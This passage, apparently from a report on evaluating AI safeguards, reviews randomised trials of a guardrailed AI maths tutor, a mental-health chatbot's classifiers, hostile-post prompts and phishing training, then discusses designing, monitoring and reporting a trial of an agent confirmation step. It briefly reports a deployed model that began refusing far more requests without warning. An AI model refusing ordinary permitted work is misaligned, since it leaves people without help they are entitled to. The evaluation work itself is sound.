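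The notes may also have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the experts may partly have been grading the AI's own text. The researchers found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or referral of malnourished children, though these comparisons involved few patients and had wide uncertainty intervals. The clearest practical change was in spending on antibiotics, which fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

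The evidence is strongest for two problems, the trial's size and the weak link between notes and health, and one design change would help with both. A new trial could enrol patients whom a mistake is more likely to harm, such as very sick infants. If 8% of them would normally suffer a treatment failure, detecting a 13% reduction in failures would take about 30,000 patients instead of 128,000. The new trial should also divide clinicians within each clinic, keep shadow mode running, and take place where nobody has used the tool before.

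## What other trials of safeguards have found

The second Kenyan trial did not settle whether better decisions on paper mean fewer people come to harm. Other researchers have tested safeguards in a Turkish high school, a mental-health app, a social network and a large American hospital system. Their results are hard to compare directly because the trials differed in how closely their outcomes reflected harm and in what alternatives they compared the safeguards with.

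### An AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers

A student who gets answers from a chatbot may finish an exercise without learning anything from it. To measure this harm, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two maths tutors built on GPT-4, or no AI, and later tested them without help. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

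In autumn 2023, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. The teacher first reviewed a topic, and the students then practised on a set of problems. Finally they sat an exam without books or laptops, in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. Only the practice period differed between the groups:

- Control classes had their textbooks and notes.
- GPT Base classes also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, which knew what problem the student was working on.
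- GPT Tutor classes had the same chatbot with extra instructions to give hints and never reveal the full solution.

The researchers assigned whole classes to groups, using a computer program that balanced the groups and worked around a limit of 52 laptops, enough for two classes at a time. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, which made the groups similar from the start. The main analysis leaves out honours classes, which are not filled at random, and covers 839 students in about 43 classes.

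In the main sample, only three class sessions went ahead without the assigned chatbot, for reasons such as laptops arriving late. Bastani and colleagues kept these sessions in their assigned group, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires, and dropping them barely changed the results. About 12% of students were absent from a typical session, with no clear difference between the groups.

The table gives scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, which account for similarity between classmates.

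| | Practice with help (95% interval) | Exam without help (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control group's average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Difference with GPT Base | +13.7 (7.6 to 19.8) | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| Difference with GPT Tutor | +36.1 (29.8 to 42.4) | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. A school that judged it by practice scores would have missed the harm to its students' maths. Asking the students would not have revealed it either, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than the control group thought it had, although their scores were no higher.

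The exam is closer to a real harm than most outcomes in this field, since the score counted towards students' final grades. But students sat it in the same session as the practice, so their scores do not show whether they still lacked the skill at the end of the year. The result for GPT Tutor also does not rule out harm, since its interval includes a loss of 2.9 points, about 9% of the control group's average.

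#### What the guardrails contributed

The effect of the guardrails is the difference between the two chatbots, which is 5.0 points in favour of GPT Tutor. The main analysis compares each chatbot only with the control group. Combining the standard errors of those two estimates as if they were independent gives an interval of roughly 0 to 10 points for the difference. The real interval is probably somewhat narrower, because both estimates use the same control group. A simpler, preregistered comparison gives a difference of 2.8 points (0.5 to 5.2), but it appears to treat every exam as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. The guardrails therefore probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

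The design also does not isolate the effect of the rule against giving answers. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, with teachers' advice on how to respond to them. GPT Base had none of this, and when researchers asked it each practice problem ten times, only 51% of its answers were correct. GPT Tutor's students may have done better in the exam because the chatbot made them work through the problems, or because it did not teach them wrong methods.

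Bastani and colleagues favour the first explanation. Students with GPT Base mostly copied in the question or asked for the answer, whereas by the fourth session the most common first message to GPT Tutor was the student's own attempt. The researchers also compared problems that GPT Base got wrong at very different rates. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. If students had been studying the wrong methods, the errors should have lowered their exam scores too.

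The published estimates support this explanation less firmly than the paper's discussion suggests. They imply that GPT Base lowered exam scores by 3.5 points on problems it always got right, and by about 5.5 points at its average error rates. Its mistakes would then account for roughly a third of the harm. But the interval around the 3.5-point drop runs from a drop of 8.8 points to a gain of 1.8, so the mistakes could account for nearly all of the harm or none of it. This part of the analysis was also not randomised, so the problems GPT-4 got wrong may have differed in other ways from those it got right.

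A trial could separate the effects of the two changes by testing four versions of the tutor, with and without the correct solutions and with and without the rule against revealing them. This is less necessary with newer models, which rarely get school maths wrong and would gain little from being given the solutions. Newer models also make copying more tempting, so an unguarded tutor might now do more damage than GPT Base did, though it might also do less.

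In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added AI tutoring to a computer program for practising maths and gave students a delayed test. The team included Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial. The results were most encouraging when the tutor was built into the program's mastery system, which requires students to get one thing right before they move on. Even then, the gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material from the first exercise. The findings fit the view that an AI tutor's value depends on what it makes students do, but they do not show how much forbidding the tutor to give answers helps by itself.

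### Guardrails in a mental-health app

Woebot is an app that leads users through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises in short chats. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploratory trial in October 2023, in which 160 American adults were randomly assigned to one of two versions of the app for two weeks. A language model wrote some of the replies in the version that 81 people received. The other 79 received a version that followed fixed rules.

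The generative version had several guardrails. A classifier checked every message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the app withheld the message from the language model and offered a list of helplines. A second classifier steered users back when they went off topic. The model's instructions prohibited diagnoses, medical advice and offensive language, and filters checked its replies before the user saw them.

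After the trial, members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and concluded that none broke the rules. Neither group had any serious or app-related adverse events. Campellone and colleagues present these results as initial evidence that such an app can use generative AI successfully with the right guardrails.

The trial tested the effect of adding a language model with guardrails to an existing app, which is useful for the company to know. It cannot show what the guardrails prevented, because nobody used the language model without them, and both groups had the classifier for signs of intended harm. Perhaps the model would have produced no forbidden replies in these conversations even without guardrails. The researchers suggest a later study to measure what each layer of the guardrails adds.

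Finding no harm among 81 people is also weak evidence of safety. If none of *n* participants has a given event, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). Here that is 3/81, or 3.7%, so the results are compatible with serious harm to as many as one in 27 users every two weeks, which would be catastrophic for any product with many users.

The number of replies is larger, but by the same rule, up to 0.14% of them, or about one in 740, could break the guardrails. The average user received 27 generated replies, so up to one user in 27 might still see a forbidden one. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one unusual user could cause several.

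The trial also excluded the people at greatest risk, including anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or was thinking about suicide with a plan or intention to act. That is a sensible precaution in an early trial, but a failed guardrail would matter most for those users. Comparing rates of a rare harm would require a far larger trial. Detecting a doubling from one to two serious events per 1,000 users with 80% power would require about 23,500 people in each group.

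The count of zero failures depends on who judged the replies. Members of the study team rated them, and all 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which makes the app and paid for the trial. The article also classifies three replies inconsistently. The app had answered in Spanish to a user who wrote in Spanish, which the results section classes as undesired behaviour that broke no guardrail, but the limitations section calls these replies "3 instances of a guardrail break". This inconsistency hardly matters for safety, but a reply that was counted as a pass might. When a user reported being hungover, the app answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That reply passed because it broke none of the written rules, but someone trying to stop drinking might find it considerably worse than a reply in Spanish.

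The trial's method of concealment is worth copying. Both groups talked to Woebot, so participants could not easily tell which version they had. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the other group. If everyone had to choose one of the two, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so the concealment worked well.

Use was high too, at about ten active days out of 14 in the generative group and nine in the other. The app detected possible signs of intended harm at least once for about a fifth of the generative group and a sixth of the other group, and offered these people a list of helplines. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many opened the list or contacted a service. Both counts would have been easy to collect and would have given some indication of how often people act on a crisis referral, although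 the trial was far too small to show whether the referral prevented any harm.

### Chatbot reminders and checks on agents

Neither OpenAI's figure on break reminders nor Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes from a randomised comparison in live use.

Companies that can run A/B tests may well have better evidence that they have not published. For example, OpenAI could randomly withhold a break reminder from some users or vary how ChatGPT presents a helpline, although it would need to think harder about the risks of the helpline test.

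Two older safeguards, prompts to reconsider a social media post and training against fraudulent emails, resemble these features and have a longer record of randomised trials. The prompts interrupt an action much as a confirmation step does. The training, like a safety warning in a chatbot, relies on busy people reading something they did not ask for.

### Prompts to reconsider a hostile post

In 2020, Twitter began testing a prompt that appeared when a user was about to send a reply that its software had flagged as insulting or hateful. The user could revise the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. According to Twitter figures reported by Nieman Lab (2021), 34% of users who saw the prompt in these early tests revised their reply or decided not to send it. Afterwards, people wrote 11% fewer offensive replies.

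Twitter then ran a larger study of an improved version with Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School. By Twitter's account, the study started in February 2021, lasted six weeks and had a control group that received no prompts. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), by Katsaros and two Twitter employees, Yang and Fratamico, reports that users eligible for prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group.

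The 34% and the 6% come from different tests, but a gap like this is to be expected. As an invented example, suppose users are about to send 100 offensive posts. The software recognises 50 of them and shows a prompt for each, and users revise or drop 17 of those 50 (34%). If they would have changed five of the 17 without a prompt, and half of the other 12 are still offensive after revision, the prompts prevent only six of the 100 offensive posts. A company therefore should not treat the share of people who respond to a prompt as the share of harm it prevents.

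The prompts also seem to have affected later behaviour. According to Twitter, as quoted by Social Media Today, users were 4% less likely to write a second offensive reply after a single prompt, and prompted users were 20% less likely to write five or more tweets of the kind that triggered the prompt. If the effect is real, a trial that assigned prompts separately for each post would have missed part of it.

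Social Media Today offers a less favorable explanation, that users learned to choose words that do not trigger the warning. This matters if the software that decides when to show the warning, or closely related software, also counts the offensive posts, because someone who replaces an insult with a code word would be counted as a success. Blinded reviewers could check for this by rating a random sample of posts.

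Interference works in the other direction. Katsaros and colleagues found that prompted tweets also drew fewer offensive replies. Some of the people who would have written those replies were presumably in the control group, so the prompts may have made that group more polite too. If so, the 6% figure understates the effect of giving everyone the prompt. Assigning whole communities to receive the prompt or not would capture more of this effect, but communities are hard to separate on a network where anyone can reply to anyone.

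The number of offensive posts is only an indirect measure of the harm that the prompt is meant to prevent. A post may frighten someone into leaving the site, or its target may never see it. A 6% fall in offensive posts could therefore mean a larger or smaller fall in distress, depending on whether the prompt mostly stops casual rudeness or sustained abuse. People who write an insult while irritated seem more likely to take it back than people who are campaigning against someone.

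Twitter also had a prompt that asked users whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it. The company reported that people opened articles 33% more often after it introduced the prompt. That figure is larger than the experiment's 6%, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from a before-and-after comparison.

### Phishing training that few people read

A phishing email tries to trick the recipient into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. This is called embedded training.

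Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested embedded training, which employees see after falling for an imitation phishing email. The trial randomly assigned each of 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, to one of five groups. Everyone received imitation phishing emails in random order over eight monthly campaigns in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked received training, which was either a page to read or interactive questions, with advice that was either general or specific to the email. Those who clicked in the control group saw only an error message.

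Control groups are particularly important here because click rates vary so much between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. If a hospital sent the holiday message in January and the password message in August, its click rate could fall sharply even if the training had no effect.

#### From assignment to attention

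Employees received very little training. In a typical campaign, only the roughly 10% who clicked the link saw the training page. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and 37% to 51%, depending on the type of training, recorded no time at all, though browser software that blocks measurement may have caused some of those zeros. Employees completed 24% of the sessions, so in a typical month only about one in 40 of those assigned training finished any.

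Ho and colleagues checked whether people had tired of the exercise. The completion rate was 23% the first time someone saw a training page and 24% after that, so fatigue does not explain the low rate. More likely, people who had just opened an email at work wanted to get on with their jobs.

#### A small effect and an awkward adjustment

Across the ten emails, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds ratio is 0.905 (95% interval 0.863 to 0.950). The effect is clearly greater than zero but small. The trial was originally sized to detect a difference of 5 points, but it could detect this smaller one because so many people each received eight emails.

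The two figures do not quite match. Applying an odds ratio of 0.905 to the control group's 13.8% gives a reduction of only about 1.1 points. This may be because the model adjusts for how often each person had failed in earlier campaigns. Training can change that number, so the adjustment may remove some of the benefit from the estimate. The two figures may also weight the months and emails differently. Either way, the benefit would still be small.

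The overall difference of 1.7 points is probably smaller than the average benefit to employees who saw a training page. By the end of the eighth campaign, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. If training had no effect on people who never saw it, the average benefit to those who did was at least 3 points (1.7/0.56). Colleagues who warned each other about a suspicious email would also have reduced the measured difference.

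Even this benefit may not come from the advice. Employees in the training groups learned that they had fallen for a simulated phishing attack, while the control group saw only an error message that didn't reveal this. Ho and colleagues cite a later, smaller trial in which training did no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. A reminder that phishing exists might work as well as the lesson. Like the Turkish tutor, the training page combined two changes, in this case the notice and the advice. A third group that received only the notice would have separated their effects.

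#### Did finishing the training help?

Among people assigned interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who had not. Among people assigned a page to read, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking again. These results seem to support more interactive training and less reading.

Neither comparison is randomised, because employees decided for themselves whether to finish. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains all of the results. They argue that if conscientious people were both more likely to finish and less likely to click, finishing should also have gone with fewer clicks among people given a page to read. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the two tasks may have selected different people. Finishing the interactive version meant answering every question,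 while finishing the other meant pressing a button at the bottom of the page. Employees also had to fail repeatedly before they could complete several sessions, which could by itself explain why those who completed several had more failures.

The randomised comparison gives no clear reason to prefer either version. Averaged over the ten emails, 12.1% of employees assigned a page to read clicked, compared with 12.0% of those assigned interactive training. So few people finished that even a real 19% reduction among them would hardly change these averages. The hospital would have to get more people to finish before it could learn whether the interactive version is better.

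#### Clicks and breaches

The trial counted clicks on imitation emails, not stolen data, and fewer clicks would not necessarily mean less theft. If an attacker sent one of these emails to all 19,789 employees, the average rates imply that training would reduce the number who click from about 2,700 to 2,400. That reduction would barely hinder an attacker who needs only one password. Training would matter more against an attack on a few people, or if it led employees to report suspicious emails sooner.

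Reporting may be a more promising outcome than resistance to phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. But employees' reports of suspicious emails, which a trial that counted only clicks would have missed, let the organisation detect new campaigns quickly with an acceptable amount of extra work. Employees also kept reporting over long periods.

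*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of continuous training. A fall over time is weak evidence unless an untrained group receives the same emails in the same months. The paper also notes that new employees accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks during periods of hiring, though they made up less than 10% of the workforce. In Dawkins and Haney's *Beyond the Click*, three cybersecurity experts discuss why many programmes fail to change behaviour and how organisations could measure them better.

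Ho and colleagues also examined the compulsory annual security course for employees. People who had just taken it clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. The researchers see this as a sign that the course does not protect against phishing. This assumes that any benefit fades within the year, as earlier studies suggest. Since every employee had to take the course, the data cannot rule out a small, lasting benefit.

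### Uptake and outcomes compared

Only the Turkish trial compared an AI product with guardrails to a similar one without them and also measured a harm. The table includes the second Kenyan trial for comparison. The uptake column mixes several stages because the trials recorded different ones.

| Safeguard | Unit assigned | Uptake | Intermediate outcome | Harm outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor that gives hints | School class | The assigned chatbot was used in all but three class sessions across both AI groups | Practice score 36.1 points above control (29.8 to 42.4) | Exam score 0.4 points below control (−2.9 to +2.1), against 5.4 below with the unguarded tutor (−9.7 to −1.1) |
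| Guardrails in a mental-health app | Individual | Users active on about 10 of 14 days | No forbidden replies among 2,207, with no unguarded version for comparison | No serious events among 81 users, compatible with a rate of up to 3.7% |
| Prompt to reconsider a post | Individual | 34% revised or withheld a reply in an earlier test | 6% fewer offensive tweets | Effect on the people targeted unknown |
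| Embedded phishing training | Individual | 24% of training sessions completed | 1.7 points fewer clicks; odds ratio 0.905 (0.863 to 0.950) | Real breaches not counted |
| AI safety check in Kenyan clinics | Clinician | Red alerts followed fully in 19.5% of reviewed cases and partially in 57.3% | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high | Odds ratio for treatment failure 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

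## Running the trial on a live product

The company has to test the confirmation step while customers rely on the agent and engineers keep changing it. The company first has to decide whether it can justify withholding the step from half of its teams.

### Whether to withhold the safeguard

Withholding a safeguard is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it works. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) make 15 recommendations for health research in *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*. They consider random assignment justified when the relevant experts are uncertain which option is better, a condition called equipoise. The confirmation step meets this condition. It might prevent losses, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and users who trust the step might stop checking their own work.

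Limited capacity can also justify making some people wait. According to *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions*, randomising the order of a rollout raises little ethical difficulty if every site will get the programme and they can't all get it at once. This argument suits safeguards that depend on people, such as trained staff who review crisis alerts, but it rarely applies to software that a company could switch on for everyone at once.

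The case against withholding is strongest when good evidence already shows that the safeguard works, the harm is severe and the safeguard places little burden on users. What people would have had without the trial also matters. Weijer and colleagues say that a trial must not deprive the comparison group of effective care they would otherwise have had, and that promising to provide it later does not justify doing so. A company that has never sold the confirmation step takes nothing away from the comparison teams by withholding it, but switching it off for half of its customers after they have relied on it for a year is much harder to defend. Similarly, a chatbot company shouldn't remove a crisis line's number for half of its users to find out how much it helps. It could compare two ways of presenting the number, although that would measure only the difference between them.

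The company can estimate how much harm withholding the step would cause. If the step works as well as the company assumes, about 135 of the 16,850 users in the comparison group will suffer a loss or exposure that the offer would have prevented (16,850 × 0.008). But releasing the step untested is risky too. If it made people careless and raised the harm rate by 0.4 percentage points, 2,000 more users of a product with 500,000 users would suffer harm every 90 days, and the company might never find out.

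Assigning two teams to the safeguard for every comparison team would raise the number of teams needed from 674 to 758, about an eighth more. But only 253 teams would go without the safeguard, a quarter fewer than with equal groups.

Staff may object even when the ethics are sound. *Alternation as a form of allocation for quality improvement studies* describes primary care staff who had to leave some patients in an "off" group. They raised no concerns at the start but later reported discomfort, especially about patients who seemed most in need, and some called the design "unethical or immoral". Account managers who feel the same way might quietly switch the step on for worried customers. A written rule would be safer. It would let any comparison team have the step on request, and require the company to record the request and still analyse the team in its assigned group.

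### Consent in a trial of whole teams

Under the Ottawa Statement, users in both groups are research participants, including those who receive nothing new. A client whose address is in a shared file could be hurt by a leak, but is generally not a participant unless the researchers contact them or collect identifiable private information about them.

Researchers must ask participants for consent unless a research ethics committee waives this. If they can't identify participants before assigning the teams, they should ask as soon as they can, and before introducing the safeguard or collecting any data. A manager can give permission for a team to take part but can't consent on behalf of its members.

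Employees may find it hard to refuse once their manager has agreed. Weijer and colleagues advise committees to pay special attention to recruitment, privacy and consent in such cases, and say that researchers should normally keep data on individual performance to themselves. In this trial, a manager should not be able to find out which employee approved a dangerous deletion.

A committee may waive consent if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk, the kind people face in daily life. *Promoting deceased organ and tissue donation registration in family physician waiting rooms* describes a trial that met these conditions, which tested a way of encouraging patients to register as donors. The researchers argued that asking every patient in a waiting room for consent was impracticable, that the risk was minimal, and that they would receive only coded health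 records that did not identify patients.

The confirmation step is probably no riskier, but the nightly comparison of folders is more intrusive because it involves users' own files. The company might get a consent waiver for the step but still need consent to collect the data. If it worries that describing the step would make users in the comparison group more careful, it could tell both groups only that it is comparing versions of the agent to reduce data losses. Weijer and colleagues recommend this kind of change to the consent process, with the committee's approval, rather than dropping consent altogether.

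Live trials differ in whether they ask participants for consent. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials published from 2014 to 2019, found that 85% obtained consent and 7% reported a waiver or no consent. When researchers gave reasons for not obtaining it, those reasons did not meet the minimum criteria in international guidance. Social media companies do not ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. It describes the risk as usually minimal, but for sensitive topics it suggests that researchers use a platform where they can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards. That advice would apply to a trial of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users.

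The Ottawa Statement covers health research, so a company testing an office tool would follow it voluntarily. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* finds that researchers need guidance on issues raised by newer trial designs, and an update is planned. *Revising ethical guidance* criticises the statement for asking researchers to justify a programme that someone else has chosen and will introduce anyway. That objection is weaker here because the company designed the safeguard and decides who gets it.

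### Why people object to experiments

People sometimes object to a randomised comparison of two policies even though they would accept either policy for everyone. Meyer and colleagues, whose work is summarised in the overview of health communication, call this the "A/B illusion". *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* similarly reports that patients were more willing to receive an experimental treatment without consent outside a study than in a randomised trial. The review points out that patients in a properly reviewed study are better protected than those whose doctor prescribes an unproven treatment. It could not establish why patients had this preference, though some may distrust a treatment chosen by chance.

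Researchers disagree about how general this aversion is. Mazar and colleagues repeated an earlier study, tried six variations, and concluded that the effect was neither generalisable nor robust. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that the direct repetition reproduced the effect perfectly, while the variations changed the original scenarios in several ways. The aversion therefore seems real in at least some situations, but the company can't infer from this how its own customers would react.

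The company should explain that the alternative to a trial is releasing the step to everyone, or to no one, without knowing whether it works. It should also take objections seriously. A customer who has nothing against randomisation may still resent learning about the trial from a newspaper.

### When the model changes during the trial

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how access to language models affects human performance. The interviewees described nine kinds of difficulty. The researchers rated only one as specific to language models: the model under study can change without warning. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study noticed that the supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse far more requests. The team could no longer access the earlier version.

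The interviews are informative about practical problems but provide little evidence of how common they are. They took place in July and August 2025, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 110 participants, and they tested the effects of having AI rather than of adding a safeguard to it.

A model update biases a trial if it reaches one group first. Suppose an update lowers the 90-day risk of a loss or exposure from 4% to 3%, whether or not a team has the confirmation step. If safeguard teams get the update on day 30 and comparison teams get it on day 60, their harm rates will be about 3.3% and 3.7%. The confirmation step would appear to prevent harm to more than three in every 1,000 users even if it did nothing.

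If both groups get the update on day 45, this false difference disappears, but the trial then measures the average effect of the step across two models. With the update, the comparison group's rate would be 3.5%, so if the step still prevents a fifth of the harm, the difference would be 0.7 points instead of 0.8. The step could also become less useful with the new model, for instance if the agent no longer proposes the mistakes that users were catching.

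Freezing the model avoids these complications. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and give every configuration an identifier, since changes to the hidden instructions, filters or tools can also affect results. A company may be able to keep a model frozen for ninety days. But it can't leave a known security flaw unrepaired during the trial, and a result for a frozen model may be out of date by the time the company publishes it.

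If freezing is impractical, the company should at least keep both groups on the same model, update it for both at the same time and log every change. An analyst can then estimate the safeguard's effect before and after each update. However, the trial will seldom have enough people to show whether an update changed the effect. Testing for a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

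A company that updates its agent every month can also define the treatment as a policy of offering the confirmation step and maintaining it as usual. The trial then measures the effect of what customers would get, but it can't show which version worked. The company should decide in advance which changes the policy allows. It could reasonably allow correcting a misleading message, but replacing the messages with an automated check would make it a different safeguard.

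A sensible compromise for the confirmation step is to allow ordinary model updates in both groups but freeze the rule that decides which actions trigger a message. If that rule changed, the shadow-mode logs from different months would not be comparable.

Users also change over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but perhaps much more after six months of practice. Changes that affect both groups equally don't bias the comparison, but they can make the result less relevant to next year's users. Comparison teams might also start using another company's agent that already asks for confirmation, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

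Interviewees suggested offering an "amnesty" after the study, so that participants could admit to using forbidden tools without penalty. The researchers could then exclude their data. In a safeguard trial, it would be better to keep everyone in the intention-to-treat analysis and use the admissions to estimate how much contamination there was.

### Monitoring harm and stopping early

Somebody has to check during the trial that neither group is being harmed unexpectedly. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting numerical thresholds in advance for when to review the trial, pause recruitment or end the trial, and recording every decision with its date. It also recommends listing possible side effects beforehand, such as over-reliance or loss of skill, and measuring them the same way in both groups. A much higher dropout rate in one group may also be a sign of harm.

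A small committee outside the product team should see the results for each group, while everyone else sees only the totals. If engineers knew the safeguard group was doing badly, they might change the product or look harder for losses there.

#### Why repeated looks are misleading

The committee can't test for significance every week and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The measured difference rises and falls by chance during the trial, so each additional test is another opportunity to produce a false positive. If the safeguard has no effect, a single test at this level finds a significant difference 5% of the time. With five tests, evenly spaced as the data accumulate, the chance that at least one is significant rises to about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

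A stricter threshold for the early analyses solves this problem. The committee might stop for benefit only if an interim result has a p-value below 0.001, which leaves the final test almost unaffected. Halfway through the trial, about 2% of comparison users will have suffered a loss or exposure. The committee could stop only if the rate in the safeguard group were below about 1.35%. If the step works as expected, the rate will be about 1.6% and the trial will continue.

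The rule for stopping early because of harm should be looser, because the company needs less evidence to withdraw a new feature than to recommend it to everyone. With a one-sided threshold of 1%, the company would stop the trial at the halfway point if the safeguard group's rate reached about 2.5%. A harmless safeguard would have at most a 1% chance of triggering this rule each time the company checks the results.

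Even with a strict threshold, trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate that benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the threshold when chance has made the effect look larger than it is. They also provide less information about side effects and about whether people keep using the safeguard.

#### Events that need an immediate response

Some events justify pausing the trial without a statistical test. If the confirmation step had a bug that deleted files when users pressed "cancel", one confirmed case would be enough reason to stop.

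Shadow mode creates a harder problem, because the company may log a danger in the comparison group and show nobody the warning, as happened before a patient's death in the first Kenyan study. The company can reasonably hide a warning about a mistaken deletion that a backup can reverse. But if the software detects an imminent threat to someone's life, a person should be ready to respond, whichever group the user is in. Responding in both groups will shrink the measured difference between them, and the organisers should allow for that when planning the trial's size.

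### How strong the evidence should be

*Principles and Guidelines*, presented at a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance, recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young, researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. It allows less strict thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends treating p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of "significant" and "non-significant".

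The stricter threshold is expensive. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 2.81, which increases the number of users by a factor of

(2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.7.

The company would need 572 teams per group instead of 337. If it kept to 337, its chance of detecting the expected benefit would fall from 80% to 50%. The 0.8-point reduction in the running example has a p-value of almost exactly 0.005, so one more loss in the safeguard group could change the conclusion.

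*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the 0.05 threshold and requiring at least 95% power in studies of whether AI makes people better at causing harm, on the grounds that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Under this rule the company would need about 558 teams per group, nearly as many as under the stricter threshold. The additional teams would reduce the risk of missing a real benefit from 20% to 5%, whereas the stricter threshold would reduce the risk of a false positive from 5% to 0.5%.

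The choice should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Wrongly rejecting a good confirmation step means that users go on losing data, while wrongly adopting a useless one wastes about 30 minutes of each user's time every 90 days and may make users feel safer than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities make more sense for a safeguard that imposes little burden and has no obvious side effects. The 0.005 threshold is more appropriate if the safeguard is burdensome, blocks many legitimate requests or would replace a protection that already works. With its planned sample, the running example qualifies for the framework's exception anyway, if the company registers the trial beforehand and the limit of 1,000 refers to people rather than teams.

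Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for claims of safety, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. A company that wants to claim the confirmation step does not increase exposures would first have to state the largest increase it would tolerate.

Most of the other guidelines fit a safeguard trial well, including naming a single primary outcome in advance, making intention-to-treat the main analysis, and measuring users' experience with AI before assignment. The guideline to keep interfaces identical in both groups apart from the AI fits less well, because a confirmation message itself changes the interface. The guidelines have not yet gone through systematic community review or testing in practice, and *Principles and Guidelines* presents them as a starting point for a standard.

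Its template for stating a result leaves little room for exaggeration. In the running example, the result would read: "Among teams using the agent, assignment to the offer of a confirmation step reduced the share of users with a data loss or exposure by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4) over 90 days, compared with the same agent without the offer." Any claim about other products or future models would need more evidence.

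### Reporting the trial

A reader can't judge a trial without knowing exactly what the company tested. The general standard for reporting randomised trials is the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a checklist of 30 items. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for clinical trials of AI, adds 14 items to an earlier version of the checklist. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, these cover details such as the algorithm's version, the source of its training data, how the developers handle updates, and how people interacted with the system. A companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, lists similar details to include in the plan that researchers write before a trial.

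The company should publish the wording of the confirmation messages, the rule that triggers them, the versions in use on each date and the instructions users received. It should also report how often users cancelled, changed or approved an action. Many AI models are closed to outsiders, so logs and records of prompts and settings may be the only way to find out later what people used.

According to *Principles and Guidelines*, both AI extensions assume a medical setting and a product that stays the same. A company whose agent changes during the trial therefore has to report more than the extensions require. Completing the checklist also doesn't make a trial reliable, because a company could report every detail of a badly chosen outcome.

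### Who should run the trial

Only the company can switch the safeguard on for selected teams, and it usually holds the records of harm. It also has a stake in the result. If it controls the analysis and the decision to publish as well, outsiders can't tell whether it chose to report the most flattering outcome or left a disappointing trial unpublished.

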